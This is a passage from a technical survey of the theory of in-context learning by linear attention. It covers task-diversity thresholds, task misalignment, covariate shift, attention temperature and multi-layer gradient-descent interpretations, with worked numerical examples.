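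Having finitely many prompts widens the gap. If $N/d$ and $n/d^2$ both become large while their ratio stays fixed, the gap for $T < d$ is

$$\left(1-\frac Td\right)\left(1 + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot\frac{Nd}{n}\right).$$

(The paper prints the inverse of the ratio $Nd/n$, which does not follow from its general error formula.) The extra term grows with $N$, so longer prompts can make the layer worse. In a direction that no training task uses, $b$ contains only random scatter, and longer prompts reduce this scatter. The pretraining data then barely constrain the corresponding entries of $A$, which can end up far from zero. These entries cause errors on a new task with real signal in that direction. For example, with $T = d/2$, $n = 4d^2$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the error on new tasks rises from 0.67 at $N = 10d$ to 0.77 at $N = 100d$ and 2.25 at $N = 1000d$. Here, too, a penalty on $A$ prevents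 the error from growing this way.

### Checks on full transformers

Lu and colleagues tested both predictions on larger models trained on fixed sets of prompts until the training error settled. They used 20, 40 and 80 features and prompts with as many examples as features. When they plotted the error against $n/d^2$, the curves for different dimensions roughly coincided, and the error curve had a peak for every architecture.

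Linear attention with all its weights trained could no longer fit all its training labels once the number of prompts reached a threshold that grew as $d^{1.87}$. The exponent was 1.66 for softmax attention alone, and 2.13 and 2.08 for transformers with two and three blocks of attention and feed-forward layers, respectively. The predicted exponent of 2 fits the deeper models well and the single softmax layer less well.

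In the two-block transformer, Lu and colleagues found that the gap between errors on training tasks and new tasks nearly closed slightly before $T = d$. Raventós and colleagues found a much higher threshold, about 2,000 tasks per feature, but theirs marks where additional training stops pushing the model towards memorisation. They also trained on far more data: 128 million prompts, or about 8,000 for each task near the threshold. Their model had already begun to depart from the memorising predictor at around 64 tasks, or 8 per feature.

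The linear theory therefore explains why a number of tasks proportional to $d$ can be enough, but it does not predict the threshold of a large transformer. One reason is that a linear layer cannot implement the memorising predictor, whatever its training loss. A transformer has more freedom to do so, which fits the finding that enlarging a small model raises its threshold. The linear scaling is also uncertain for transformers, since the evidence for it comes from three values of $d$. In the experiments of Li, Ildiz and colleagues, the error curves lined up at equal $T/d^2$ instead.

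### When test tasks differ from pretraining tasks

Lu and colleagues drew the test tasks from the same isotropic prior as the training tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* allows any covariance for either. Letey, Lu and Pehlevan, in *Pretrain–Test Task Alignment Model for In-Context Learning by Linear Attention*, give the full formula with separate prompt lengths for pretraining and testing. Let $C_{\text{test}}$ be the covariance of the test tasks multiplied by $d$, and let $c$ be the variance of their signal. The error is then

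$$\rho + (\rho + c)\,\frac{\lVert A\rVert_F^2}{M} + \frac1d\operatorname{tr}\left(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal K\right), \qquad \mathcal K = (I-A)^\top(I-A),$$

where $A$ is the fitted matrix, and in the limit one can replace $\lVert A\rVert_F^2/d$ and $\mathcal K$ by their averages over pretraining sets. The middle term is sampling error, which a longer test prompt reduces. The last term is the *misalignment error*. It equals the average of $\lVert w - Aw\rVert^2$ over test tasks, which is the part of the task vector that the layer would get wrong even with an endless test prompt.

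For $n > d^2$ and negligible penalty, $\mathcal K$ has two parts:

$$\mathcal K = z^2(\hat C+zI)^{-2} + g\,(\hat C+zI)^{-1}.$$

Here $g$ is $d^2/n$ times the error on training tasks, and $z$ is $d/N$ times the variance of the pretraining labels. The first part comes from shrinkage and the second from random errors in $A$. Both are largest in directions that rarely appeared in the pretraining tasks, so test tasks in those directions are the hardest.

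To see whether this measure also works for other models, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment* fixed one pretraining prior and tested a two-layer softmax transformer on many task covariances. The rank correlation between the misalignment error and the transformer's actual error was 0.99. A much simpler measure, $\operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$, where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the covariance of the pretraining prior, had a correlation of 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from how strongly pretraining covered the directions that matter at test time. Centred kernel alignment, a general score for how similar two matrices are, had a correlation of only 0.39. Similarity predicts the error poorly because, for a fixed signal variance and $n > d^2$, the error is lowest when all the test tasks lie along the single strongest direction of the pretraining prior, rather than when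 they resemble the whole prior.

According to the formula, adding pretraining tasks can increase the error if the test tasks are poorly aligned with the prior. Pretraining on the test distribution is also not always best. When both task covariances have eigenvalues that fall as a power of their rank and there are few distinct tasks, a somewhat steeper decay in pretraining than at test reduces the error. The layer then learns a few important directions well instead of many badly. The advantage fades as the number of tasks grows, and too steep a decay leaves out directions that the test tasks need.

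### Tasks that share a subspace

If the task vectors all lie in an unknown subspace of dimension $r$, any $r$ of them in general position span it, so the transition should move from $T = d$ to $T = r$. Takanami and colleagues confirmed this with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and their simulations agree.

They give closed formulas for noiseless labels, very long pretraining prompts and $n > d^2$. Let $s$ be the smaller of $r/d$ and $T/d$. The error on training tasks is

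$$E = \frac{s\,d}{M}\left(1 + \frac{1-s}{n/d^2-1}\right).$$

New tasks from the same subspace also have this error if $r < T$. For unrestricted tasks, the error is $1 - 2s + (1+M/d)E$.

With $T = d/2$, $n = 4d^2$ and test prompts of $4d$ examples, the error on new tasks is 0.73 if the tasks have full rank. If they have rank $d/4$, it falls to 0.08, but the error on tasks outside their subspace rises to 0.89. A low rank reduces the number of distinct tasks the layer needs, but the formula still peaks at $n = d^2$ prompts because $A$ still has $d^2$ entries.

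Low-rank tasks also give finite pretraining prompts an unexpected advantage. With infinitely long pretraining prompts, $b$ has no component outside the task subspace, so training never changes the entries of $A$ that act there. Those entries keep their random starting values, which hurt predictions on a finite test prompt. With finite pretraining prompts, $b$ has some scatter in every direction, and training adjusts $A$ to suppress it. In the simulations, a layer trained on infinitely long prompts did worse than one trained on finite prompts. Finite pretraining prompts have the same effect as a penalty on $A$ with strength proportional to $d/N$.

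In a one-layer softmax model with 20 features, the errors on training tasks and on new tasks from the subspace also fell as the rank decreased, but without a sharp transition.

### Correlated inputs

If the query is independent of the examples, the effective prompt length that Letey and colleagues derived for correlated inputs also applies to these learning curves. In the notation used here, $z$ increases from $(1+\rho)d/N$ to $(k+\rho)d/N$, where $k$ is their measure of correlation strength. The best achievable error rises, but the peak stays at $n = d^2$ and the transition at $T = d$.

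However, if the correlations extend over a fixed share of the prompt, the fitted matrix and its error may not converge as $d$ grows. Two pretraining sets of the same size can then produce noticeably different errors, so a single learning curve no longer describes the layer's error.

### Class labels instead of numbers

*In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numerical labels with classes 0 and 1. The probability of class 1 is a sigmoid of $\beta w^\top x$, where $w$ has length 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly the label depends on the input. The layer's output passes through the same sigmoid to give a probability, and training minimises the logistic loss instead of the squared error.

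Before the sigmoid, the output for a new prompt behaves like

$$\bar a\, c\; w^\top x_{\text{query}} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise variance} = \frac{\lVert A\rVert_F^2}{2M} + c^2\,\frac{\lVert A - \bar a I\rVert_F^2}{d},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average diagonal entry of $A$, and the constant $c$ is the average product of an input's component along $w$ and its label. The first part of the noise comes from the finite test prompt. The second comes from finite pretraining, which leaves $A$ uneven across directions when it should be a multiple of the identity.

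Since the output is a probability, its scale matters as well as its sign. The layer is *calibrated* if, for example, 70 per cent of the queries to which it assigns a probability of 70 per cent belong to class 1. More pretraining prompts reduce the noise but do not always improve calibration. Depending on the setting, the layer may instead move between underconfidence and overconfidence.

In classification, training on too few prompts leaves the unpenalized logistic loss with no finite minimizer, instead of causing the peak seen in regression. This happens when some $A$ classifies every training query correctly, because scaling $A$ up then always reduces the loss further. If the labels are coin flips, a classical result is that the threshold for this failure is two data points per coefficient, which is $n = 2d^2$ here. A stronger signal or longer prompts make the classes easier to separate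 and raise the threshold. Below the threshold, the layer needs a penalty or early stopping.

The derivation is again heuristic. The predicted distribution closely matched the outputs of linear attention with all its weights trained. Softmax attention gave less variable outputs and matched the prediction only qualitatively.

### Five results compared

Zhang and colleagues' error formula gives the average error as a function of the two prompt lengths once pretraining is perfect. Duraisamy's Chebyshev bound limits the error on a single query. Wu and colleagues bound how many tasks are enough when the features have unequal variances. Bai, Chen and colleagues use a uniform-convergence bound to address whether finite pretraining suffices for a deeper transformer to match a chosen algorithm. Lu and colleagues' limit gives the whole learning curve, including the regions where more data makes the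 layer worse.

The results differ considerably in an example with 20 isotropic features, noiseless labels with variance 1, and prompts of 200 examples. After perfect pretraining, the exact formula gives an average error of 0.095. For a gradient step of size 1, the Chebyshev bound guarantees an error below 0.83 on 95 per cent of queries.

Suppose that finite pretraining may add at most 0.01 to the error. According to the high-dimensional limit, this takes about 4,000 prompts, compared with the earlier rough estimates of 40,000 from the bound of Wu and colleagues and 4 million from the uniform-convergence bound. The first two figures differ by a factor of ten mainly because Wu and colleagues use the full variance of the labels as the noise level, whereas the exact calculation uses only the error that remains with the best layer. The two analyses also cover different training methods, so the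 comparison is rough.

| Result | What is random | What is finite | Main assumptions | Rate | Constants known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt-length formula (Zhang and colleagues) | test prompt and query | $N$, $M$ | Gaussian inputs with any covariance; best $A$ for noiseless linear tasks | $1/M + 1/N^2$ | yes |
| Chebyshev bound (Duraisamy) | test prompt and query | $M$ | isotropic Gaussian inputs; one fixed task; step size 1 | $d/(M\sqrt\delta)$ without noise, with probability $1-\delta$ | yes |
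| Task-complexity bound (Wu and colleagues) | pretraining prompts, test prompt and query | $T$, $N$ | Gaussian inputs with any covariance; isotropic task prior; one pass of gradient descent on $A$ | $D_{\text{eff}}/T_{\text{eff}}$ plus remaining training error; at worst about $d^2/T$ | no |
| Uniform-convergence bound (Bai, Chen and colleagues) | pretraining prompts, test prompt and query | $T$, $N$ | multi-layer ReLU attention; training reaches the lowest loss | $\sqrt{\kappa^2d^2/T} + d\sigma^2/N$, up to logarithms | no |
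| High-dimensional limit (Lu and colleagues) | tasks, pretraining prompts, test prompt and query | $N/d$, $T/d$, $n/d^2$ | isotropic Gaussian inputs and tasks; ridge fit of $A$; $d \to \infty$ | $E_*\,n/(n-d^2)$ for $n > d^2$ and one task per prompt | yes |

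## What happens when the prompt's covariance differs from the stored one

With noiseless labels, $b = Sw$, so the layer predicts

$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top A S w .$$

The correct answer is $x_{\text{query}}^\top w$, so the prediction is accurate for every task and query if $AS$ is close to the identity. Because $A$ is fixed and $S$ depends only on the inputs in the examples, $AS$ changes when those inputs change but not when the task vector or query does.

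### New tasks and new queries

When prompts are long in both pretraining and testing, $A$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$ and $S$ is close to $\Lambda$, so the layer predicts well for any $w$. Zhang and colleagues point out that this includes vectors the task prior would almost never produce. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* shows that a shift in the task distribution does matter when prompts are short or pretraining tasks are few.

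The query can also come from a new distribution, provided it is independent of the examples. The prediction error is $x_{\text{query}}^\top (AS - I)w$, which is small for long prompts. Multiplying the query by ten multiplies both the error and the label by ten, so the relative error stays the same.

Suppose a prompt has fewer examples than features, and the query is chosen to be orthogonal to all their inputs. Under an isotropic task prior, the examples carry no information about the answer, so the best guess is zero. Garg and colleagues found in 2022 that their trained transformers predicted zero. Zhang and colleagues write that the linear layer does the same, but this holds only if $A$ is a multiple of the identity. With $A = \operatorname{diag}(0.25, 1)$, one example at $(1, 1)$ and the query $(1, -1)$, the score is $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$, so the layer predicts $-0.75$ times the example's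 label, even though that label is irrelevant.

### A new input covariance

A *covariate shift* is a change in the input distribution between pretraining and test. If the new covariance is $\Lambda'$ and prompts are long, the layer's implied weights are $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' w$ instead of $w$.

The simplest shift multiplies all inputs by a constant $c$. Then $\Lambda' = c^2\Lambda$, and the predicted slope is $c^2$ times the correct one. For the prompt "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 5 → ?", a stored value of $A = 0.4$ gives the correct answer of 15. If someone records the same inputs in millimetres instead of centimetres, the prompt becomes "10 → 3, 20 → 6, 50 → ?". The average of $y_i x_i$ is now 75, and the layer predicts $0.4 \times 75 \times 50 = 1500$. Least squares still gives 15, because it computes its inverse from the rescaled inputs.

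After such a rescaling, the squared error relative to the variance of the labels is $(c^2-1)^2$. Halving the inputs gives an error of 0.56, and doubling them gives 9. Always predicting zero gives 1, so the layer does worse than that once $c$ exceeds about 1.4. The error approaches 1 as the inputs shrink toward zero, but grows without limit as they get larger.

Garg and colleagues' transformers also failed when the inputs were rescaled. Zhang and colleagues conclude that those transformers were not running least squares, even though the transformers' predictions closely matched those of least squares on ordinary prompts.

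For a general shift, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, give the exact error in the limit of long prompts. For one layer and test tasks with covariance $C'$, it is

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(C'\,(\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' - I)^\top \Lambda'\,(\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' - I)\right).$$

They call the pretrained solution brittle and illustrate this by rotating the covariance, which keeps the eigenvalues but turns the directions they belong to. Evaluating the formula for $\Lambda = \operatorname{diag}(4, 1)$ and isotropic tasks with $\tau^2 = 1$ gives:

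| Rotation of the covariance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
| 10° | 0.36 |
| 30° | 4.4 |
| 45° | 12 |
| 90° | 37 |

Always predicting zero gives an error equal to the label variance, which is 5 at every angle, and the layer does worse than that once the rotation is a little over 30 degrees. The added error comes mainly from the direction in which the stored matrix has its larger entry. That entry is large because the features varied little in that direction during pretraining, so the layer amplifies the extra variance that the rotation puts there. In Bordelon and colleagues' simulations, the error of deeper models pretrained on one covariance also rose with the rotation.

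Some changes of covariance do not hurt predictions. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists two tests by Garg and colleagues. Their transformers still predicted well when all the inputs came from a random 10-dimensional subspace, but did worse when the covariance was skewed, with eigenvalues proportional to $1/i^2$. A linear layer with $A = I$ would behave similarly. If the inputs have variance 1 within the subspace, $S$ is close to the projection onto it. The query also lies in the subspace, so the projection does not change the prediction. A skewed covariance rescales the weight in each direction by a different factor.

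Moving the mean of the inputs has much the same effect as a change of covariance. If the inputs have mean $\mu$, $S$ approaches $\Lambda + \mu\mu^\top$, and the prediction gains an unwanted term $(x_{\text{query}}^\top\Lambda^{-1}\mu)(\mu^\top w)$. For one feature with variance 1 and mean 1, the layer predicts twice the correct value. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that a layer closer to softmax attention avoids this problem. They replace the softmax by its first-order approximation, which gives example $i$ the weight

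$$\frac1M + \frac{z_i - \bar z}{M},$$

where $z_i$ is its score and $\bar z$ is the average score. Subtracting the average score has the effect of centring the inputs. In their simulations, this layer approached the best possible predictor as prompts grew, while linear attention did not.

Finite pretraining prompts also shift the input covariance at which the layer is most accurate. With 20 isotropic features of variance 1 and noiseless pretraining prompts of 20 examples, the learned matrix is $0.49\,I$. On long test prompts, the layer is most accurate when the inputs have about twice the pretraining variance.

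All these failures occur only when the shift is absent from pretraining. In Li and colleagues' retrieval setting, the examples also resemble the query during pretraining, so the resemblance helps the layer. If a layer pretrained on long prompts of independent examples received retrieved examples at test time, its predictions would be too large, by a factor of about 1.8 in the earlier example with 20 features.

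### Pretraining on many covariances

An obvious remedy is to vary the covariance during pretraining, which Zhang and colleagues studied in 2023. For each prompt, they drew a new diagonal covariance $\Lambda$ with independent positive diagonal entries, then drew the example and query features from a distribution with that covariance. The layer still has only one matrix $A$ for all prompts.

One might expect the best $A$ to be the average of the inverse covariances, or else the inverse of the average covariance. It is neither, as one feature is enough to show. Suppose the variance is $\lambda$ in a given prompt, and prompts are so long that $S = \lambda$. The layer's weight is $A\lambda w$. The query also has variance $\lambda$, so the expected squared error in this prompt is

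$$\lambda\,(A\lambda - 1)^2\, w^2 .$$

Averaging over prompts gives $\left(A^2\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3] - 2A\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2] + \mathbb{E}[\lambda]\right)w^2$, which is lowest at

$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]} .$$

When all prompts shared one covariance, the query's covariance cancelled from the formula for $A$. Here that covariance varies with the prompt, so high-variance prompts have more influence on the best $A$, which fits them at the expense of the others.

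If the variance is 1 or 3 equally often, $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2] = 5$ and $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3] = 14$. The candidates compare as follows, with errors in units of $w^2$:

| Stored value | Prediction multiplied by, at variance 1 | Prediction multiplied by, at variance 3 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/14 = 0.357 | 0.36 | 1.07 | 0.21 |
| inverse of the average, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
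| average of the inverses, 0.667 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.56 |
| zero | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With the best value, the layer is nearly right on high-variance prompts and recovers about a third of the weight on the others. More data would not remove the remaining error, because the calculation already assumes infinitely long prompts and unlimited pretraining.

In the earlier one-feature example, $S$ was 0.5 or 1.5, and the best value was 0.8. Only the sample variance differed between prompts, and the query always had variance 1. If 0.5 and 1.5 were the population variances, so the query's variance also changed, the best value would be 0.71.

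Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers any number of features and finite pretraining prompts. Gradient flow from a suitable start reaches

$$A = \mathbb{E}[\Lambda^2]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda^3 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}\Lambda^2\right]^{-1},$$

which becomes $\mathbb{E}[\Lambda^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Lambda^3]^{-1}$ for long prompts. The proof follows the one for a fixed covariance, with the same conservation law and another Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Any off-diagonal entries in the starting matrix decay to zero. So training does find the best matrix, but the best matrix is not good enough.

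The paper's example draws the feature variances $\lambda$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Then $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2] = 2$ and $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3] = 6$, so $A = I/3$, and the prediction averaged over covariances is a third of the correct value. The layer is more accurate than this average suggests, because it multiplies each weight by $\lambda/3$, and the features it shrinks most have low variance and contribute little to the label. Its expected squared error is a third of the label variance, so it explains the other two thirds.

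Preconditioning gives no benefit when the covariance rotates randomly from prompt to prompt. Suppose every prompt has the eigenvalues 4 and 1, but in random directions. By symmetry, the best $A$ for isotropic tasks is a multiple of the identity. For long prompts the multiple is $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda^2/\operatorname{tr}\Lambda^3 = 17/65$, or about 0.26, which is also the best single step size for a fixed $\Lambda = \operatorname{diag}(4, 1)$. The error is 0.55, compared with zero for a layer that stores the correct inverse. Bordelon and colleagues find that in this setting, unlike with a fixed covariance, additional layers help even with infinitely long prompts.

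### What larger transformers tolerate

In the same 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a full transformer has the same weakness. They trained GPT-2 models with 12 layers and 8 heads on noiseless regressions with 20 features, using prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. They trained some models only on inputs with identity covariance, and others on prompts that each had their own diagonal covariance with exponentially distributed diagonal entries. The test prompts had either the identity covariance or new random covariances multiplied by 1, 4 or 9, which scales the inputs by 1, 2 or 3.

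GPT-2 models trained on the identity covariance succeeded on random covariances at scale 1 but failed at scales 4 and 9. A linear self-attention layer trained the same way would fail even at scale 1. With $A = I$ and long prompts, its squared error would be 3 times the label variance at scale 1 and 81 times at scale 4.

Training on random covariances helped at the higher scales, and longer training prompts reduced the error further, but at scale 9 these models did not match least squares. The linear layer with $A = I/3$ would have errors of 0.33, 6.3 and 43 times the label variance at the three scales. The test at scale 9 is severe even for a model trained on random covariances, because the average variance over the 20 features in a training prompt is 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.22. The training data therefore varied the shape of the covariance much more than its overall size.

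Every model's error also spiked when a test prompt was longer than the training prompts, whichever covariance the model was trained or tested on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the *positional encodings*, vectors that the model adds to each token to mark its place in the sequence. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position. Training never updates the vectors for positions beyond the training length, so they keep their random starting values. Zhang and colleagues cite as support concurrent work in which removing the encodings improved predictions on longer prompts, but they could not explain why the spike was smaller when the inputs had higher variance. The linear layer has no positional encodings, so this cause does not apply to it.

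*Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) also found limited tolerance in transformers trained on tasks from a mixture distribution. They handled inputs scaled by 0.33, 0.5 or 2 to some extent, but not much larger scale factors. The ideal Bayesian predictor for that mixture was less sensitive to scaling.

*Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes drawing each feature's variance uniformly between 0 and 2 for every pretraining prompt. With 8 features, this made a transformer more robust to shifted inputs. One of the four test distributions had covariance $4I$, outside the training range. The same pretraining method would do little for a linear layer, which would store $A = \frac23 I$ and make predictions 2.7 times too large at covariance $4I$.

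So a transformer can use varied pretraining in a way that one linear layer cannot, presumably because it can adapt its computation to the prompt's covariance. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) studies how additional layers make this possible when the covariance's eigenvalues lie in a given range. According to *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026), there is still no general theory of distribution shift for softmax attention. Its analysis, also for linear regression, traces performance to the balance between the attention weights that pick out the correct feature and those that let other features interfere.

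### Adjusting the temperature

The scaling error can be corrected at test time by changing the *attention temperature*, the constant by which standard attention divides its scores before the softmax. Demir and Doğan study the effects of this change. (The attention temperature is unrelated to the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its next word.) In a linear layer, raising the temperature from 1 to $\theta$ replaces $A$ by $A/\theta$. If the inputs are $c$ times too large, $\theta = c^2$ restores the correct slope.

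For their approximation to softmax, Demir and Doğan prove that the error under a shift in inputs, tasks or noise has the form

$$\frac{p}{\theta^2} - \frac{q}{\theta} + r,$$

where $p$, $q$ and $r$ depend on the pretrained weights and the test distribution. If $p$ and $q$ are positive, the best temperature is $\theta = 2p/q$.

The same calculation is short for a linear layer with $A = I$. If the test inputs have covariance $vI$, the best temperature is

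$$\theta = v\left(1 + \frac{d+1}{M}\right) + \frac{d}{M}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2} .$$

For $v = 1$, this is the reciprocal of the tuned step size from the section on finite prompts. The temperature therefore corrects for short prompts and noisy labels as well as for scale. It approaches $v$ as the prompt grows. Demir and Doğan likewise find that the best temperature rises with the noise and that noise matters less in long prompts.

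A single temperature cannot correct a shift that differs between directions. Suppose a layer has stored the inverse of $\operatorname{diag}(4, 1)$ and the test covariance is $\operatorname{diag}(1, 4)$, which is the 90-degree rotation in the table above. The best temperature for long prompts, 3.9, reduces the error from 37 to 0.88. This improvement comes from fitting the feature that now has high variance, and the layer retains only 6 per cent of the other feature's weight.

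Demir and Doğan also tried the correction on a GPT-2 model that Garg and colleagues had trained on isotropic inputs. When the input covariance changed from $I$ to $3I$, the error no longer fell steadily as the prompt grew. Adjusting the temperature in every layer reduced the error and made it fall more steadily.

Using the formula requires knowing the test distribution. Demir and Doğan suggest a substitute that can be measured from the attention scores. They make the temperature proportional to the mean square of the scores between different tokens, divided by the mean score of a token with itself. For $A = I$ and inputs with covariance $vI$, this ratio is exactly $v$. But in their regression model the scores depend only on the inputs, so the ratio doesn't depend on label noise, even though the exact formula does.

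They tested label noise in a language model by giving Llama 2 7B (2023) science questions with worked examples, some of which had wrong but related answers. The best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers, as the theory predicts for noise. They treat the wrong answers as a stand-in for distribution shift because they expect such answers to conflict with patterns in the pretraining data. But since the experiment varied label noise, it is not evidence about shifts in the input covariance. They call the rule for choosing the temperature preliminary.

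### Computing the inverse from the prompt

A more thorough remedy is to stop relying on a stored inverse. The *Mesa layer* solves a regularised regression on the prompt itself, so a change in the covariance changes the inverse too. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) describes how it works. The layer maintains the inverse of a running sum of $kk^\top$ over the tokens' key vectors $k$. When a new token arrives, the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse $P$ without inverting a matrix again:

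$$P \;\leftarrow\; P - \frac{P k k^\top P}{1 + k^\top P k} .$$

In the prompt "10 → 3, 20 → 6, 50 → ?", the sum of the squared inputs is 500 and the sum of the products is 150. Ignoring the regulariser, the weight is 150/500 = 0.3, which gives a prediction of 15 regardless of the units used for the inputs.

The regulariser makes the layer slightly sensitive to scale. If it adds 0.1 to a sample variance of 1, the layer retains 91 per cent of the weight. This rises to 99 per cent if the inputs are three times as large and falls to 53 per cent if they are a third as large. The layer can never overshoot the weight, whereas a layer with a stored matrix can.

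The updates must run one after another, which is slow on hardware built for parallel work. *MesaNet* (2025) therefore presents a version that processes the sequence in parallel chunks. It solves each regression approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an estimate step by step using only matrix-vector products. Computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, which *Preconditioned DeltaNet* gives as 30.

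## What several layers add

A single layer takes one step with its stored matrix, and nothing afterwards corrects the error. A second layer can measure the remaining error on the prompt's examples and reduce it, so a rough stored matrix can be good enough in a deep model.

### One gradient step per layer

In 2023 Ahn and colleagues studied stacks of linear attention layers in which each layer's only nonzero weights are a $d \times d$ block $A$ in the key-query matrix and the bottom-right entry of the value matrix. They state in Lemma 1 that $L$ such layers make the same prediction as $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent on the prompt's squared error, starting from zero.

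A restricted layer changes only the label slots of the tokens. If $v$ is the weight vector after some number of steps, the layers so far have subtracted $v^\top x$ from the label slot of each token with input $x$. An example's slot then holds its residual $y_i - v^\top x_i$, which the next layer treats as a label. The query's slot started at zero, so it now holds $-v^\top x_{\text{query}}$, and the prediction is the negative of this entry. Masking made no difference for one layer with zero cross terms, but from the second layer on, the query's slot is no longer zero and would distort the average over examples without masking.

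Each layer replaces $v$ by $v - A(Sv - b)$. Without noise $b = Sw$, so the error $w - v$ becomes $(I - AS)(w - v)$. If all layers share the same $A$, the error after $L$ layers is

$$(I - AS)^L\, w .$$

One layer is accurate only if $AS$ is close to the identity, but many layers are accurate whenever the eigenvalues of $AS$ lie strictly between 0 and 2. Using several layers brings in $S$, the prompt's sample covariance, which a single layer never uses. For example, with $A = aI$, one layer produces the weights $ab$, while two layers produce $(2aI - a^2S)\,b$.

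With noisy labels, the steps converge to the least squares solution, which amplifies the noise. Stopping after a few steps limits this amplification, much as a ridge penalty does. Bordelon and colleagues found that label noise also lowers the best step size.

### How rough the stored matrix can be

In the previous section, a layer pretrained on one feature whose variance was either 1 or 3 stored the value 5/14. Applying that value repeatedly to long prompts leaves the following share of the correct slope, where a minus sign means that the model has overshot:

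| Layers | Variance 1 | Variance 3 | Variance 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | −7% | −114% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.5% | 131% |
| 5 | 11% | under 0.1% | −195% |

Above a variance of 5.6, each step overshoots by more than the error it corrects, so additional layers make the prediction worse.

The best stored value also depends on the number of layers. For five layers it is 0.47, which reduces the average squared error to 0.001, compared with 0.21 for the best single layer. As the number of layers grows, the best value approaches $2/(1+3) = 0.5$, where the error shrinks equally fast at both variances.

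Several layers also help when the population covariance never changes but prompts are short, because the sample covariance still varies between prompts. For isotropic inputs and noiseless labels, Bordelon and colleagues showed that training $L$ layers finds the best step size for $L$ steps of plain gradient descent. For a large number of features and four examples per feature, their formula gives an error of 20 per cent of the label variance with one layer, 7 per cent with two and 0.7 per cent with five. (The one-layer error printed in the paper is the square of the correct value.) As the number of layers grows without limit, the error approaches that of least squares, which is zero here. If prompts are long and the covariance is fixed, one layer storing $\Lambda^{-1}$ is exact, so more layers cannot reduce the error.

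In the earlier example of a randomly rotated covariance with eigenvalues 4 and 1, the best single layer has an error of 0.55 on long prompts. Five layers reduce it to 0.012.

Bordelon and colleagues also worked out how fast the error falls when the eigenvalues follow a power law, with the $k$-th eigenvalue proportional to $k^{-\nu}$. With a bounded step size, $L$ steps can learn directions whose variance is above roughly $1/L$. If the label variance in all directions with variance below $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^\beta$, the error falls as $L^{-\beta}$. Limiting the number of features the model can represent, its *width*, adds an error term that scales as width$^{-\nu\beta}$. Balancing the two terms means increasing the depth in proportion to width$^\nu$, so the best depth for a given width depends on how quickly the eigenvalues decay.

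These rates are specific to linear attention. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) reports that with nonlinear attention, the loss falls in proportion to $1/L$ for every spectrum tested. The nonlinear models learn strong and weak directions in parallel rather than one after another, as the linear models do. The experiments assume prompts so long that some example lies arbitrarily close to the query, so a model can also do well by copying that example's label.

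### What training is known to find

Lemma 1 describes what suitable weights can compute, but it doesn't show whether training finds them. Most of Ahn and colleagues' results for several layers concern *critical points*, where the gradient is zero. Such a point can be a global minimum or a saddle like the one at zero.

Their Theorem 2 does identify a global minimum for two restricted layers when the matrices are symmetric and the inputs and tasks are isotropic. Some pair of diagonal matrices attains this minimum, so the model takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each feature.

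Theorem 3 covers any number of layers and any covariance $\Lambda$, with task covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$. It shows that the gradient of the full loss gets arbitrarily close to zero among settings where each layer's matrix is a multiple of $\Lambda^{-1}$, possibly a different multiple in each layer. This does not guarantee an exact critical point, because the gradient might approach zero only as the weights grow without limit. Ahn and colleagues also proved that the loss can have several critical points, so finding one does not show which one training reaches.

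Theorem 4 relaxes the restriction by letting each layer change the inputs as well as the labels. A second matrix $B$ controls the change, and the theorem shows that there are near-critical points where $A$ is a multiple of $\Lambda^{-1}$ and $B$ is a multiple of the identity. For isotropic inputs this is *GD++*, an algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues had found in trained models in 2022. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer replaces every input $x$ by $(I - cS)x$ for some constant $c$. This shrinks the high-variance directions most. If a prompt's sample covariance has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, then $c = 0.25$ changes them to 0.58 and 0.32. The condition number falls from 4 to 1.8, so the next gradient step can act more evenly on both directions.

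In 2023 Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer models with five features, using prompts of 20 examples for the restricted form. The population variances were 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, along randomly rotated directions. All three matrices started at random values and converged to multiples of $\Lambda^{-1}$, and the loss approached zero. The less restricted form, with prompts of 10 examples, converged to the weights in Theorem 4. Its step sizes grew from the first layer to the third, as expected if the earlier layers had improved the conditioning. A better solution could reduce losses this close to zero only slightly, so these points may well be global minima, but the theorems do not prove it.

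### Repeating one layer

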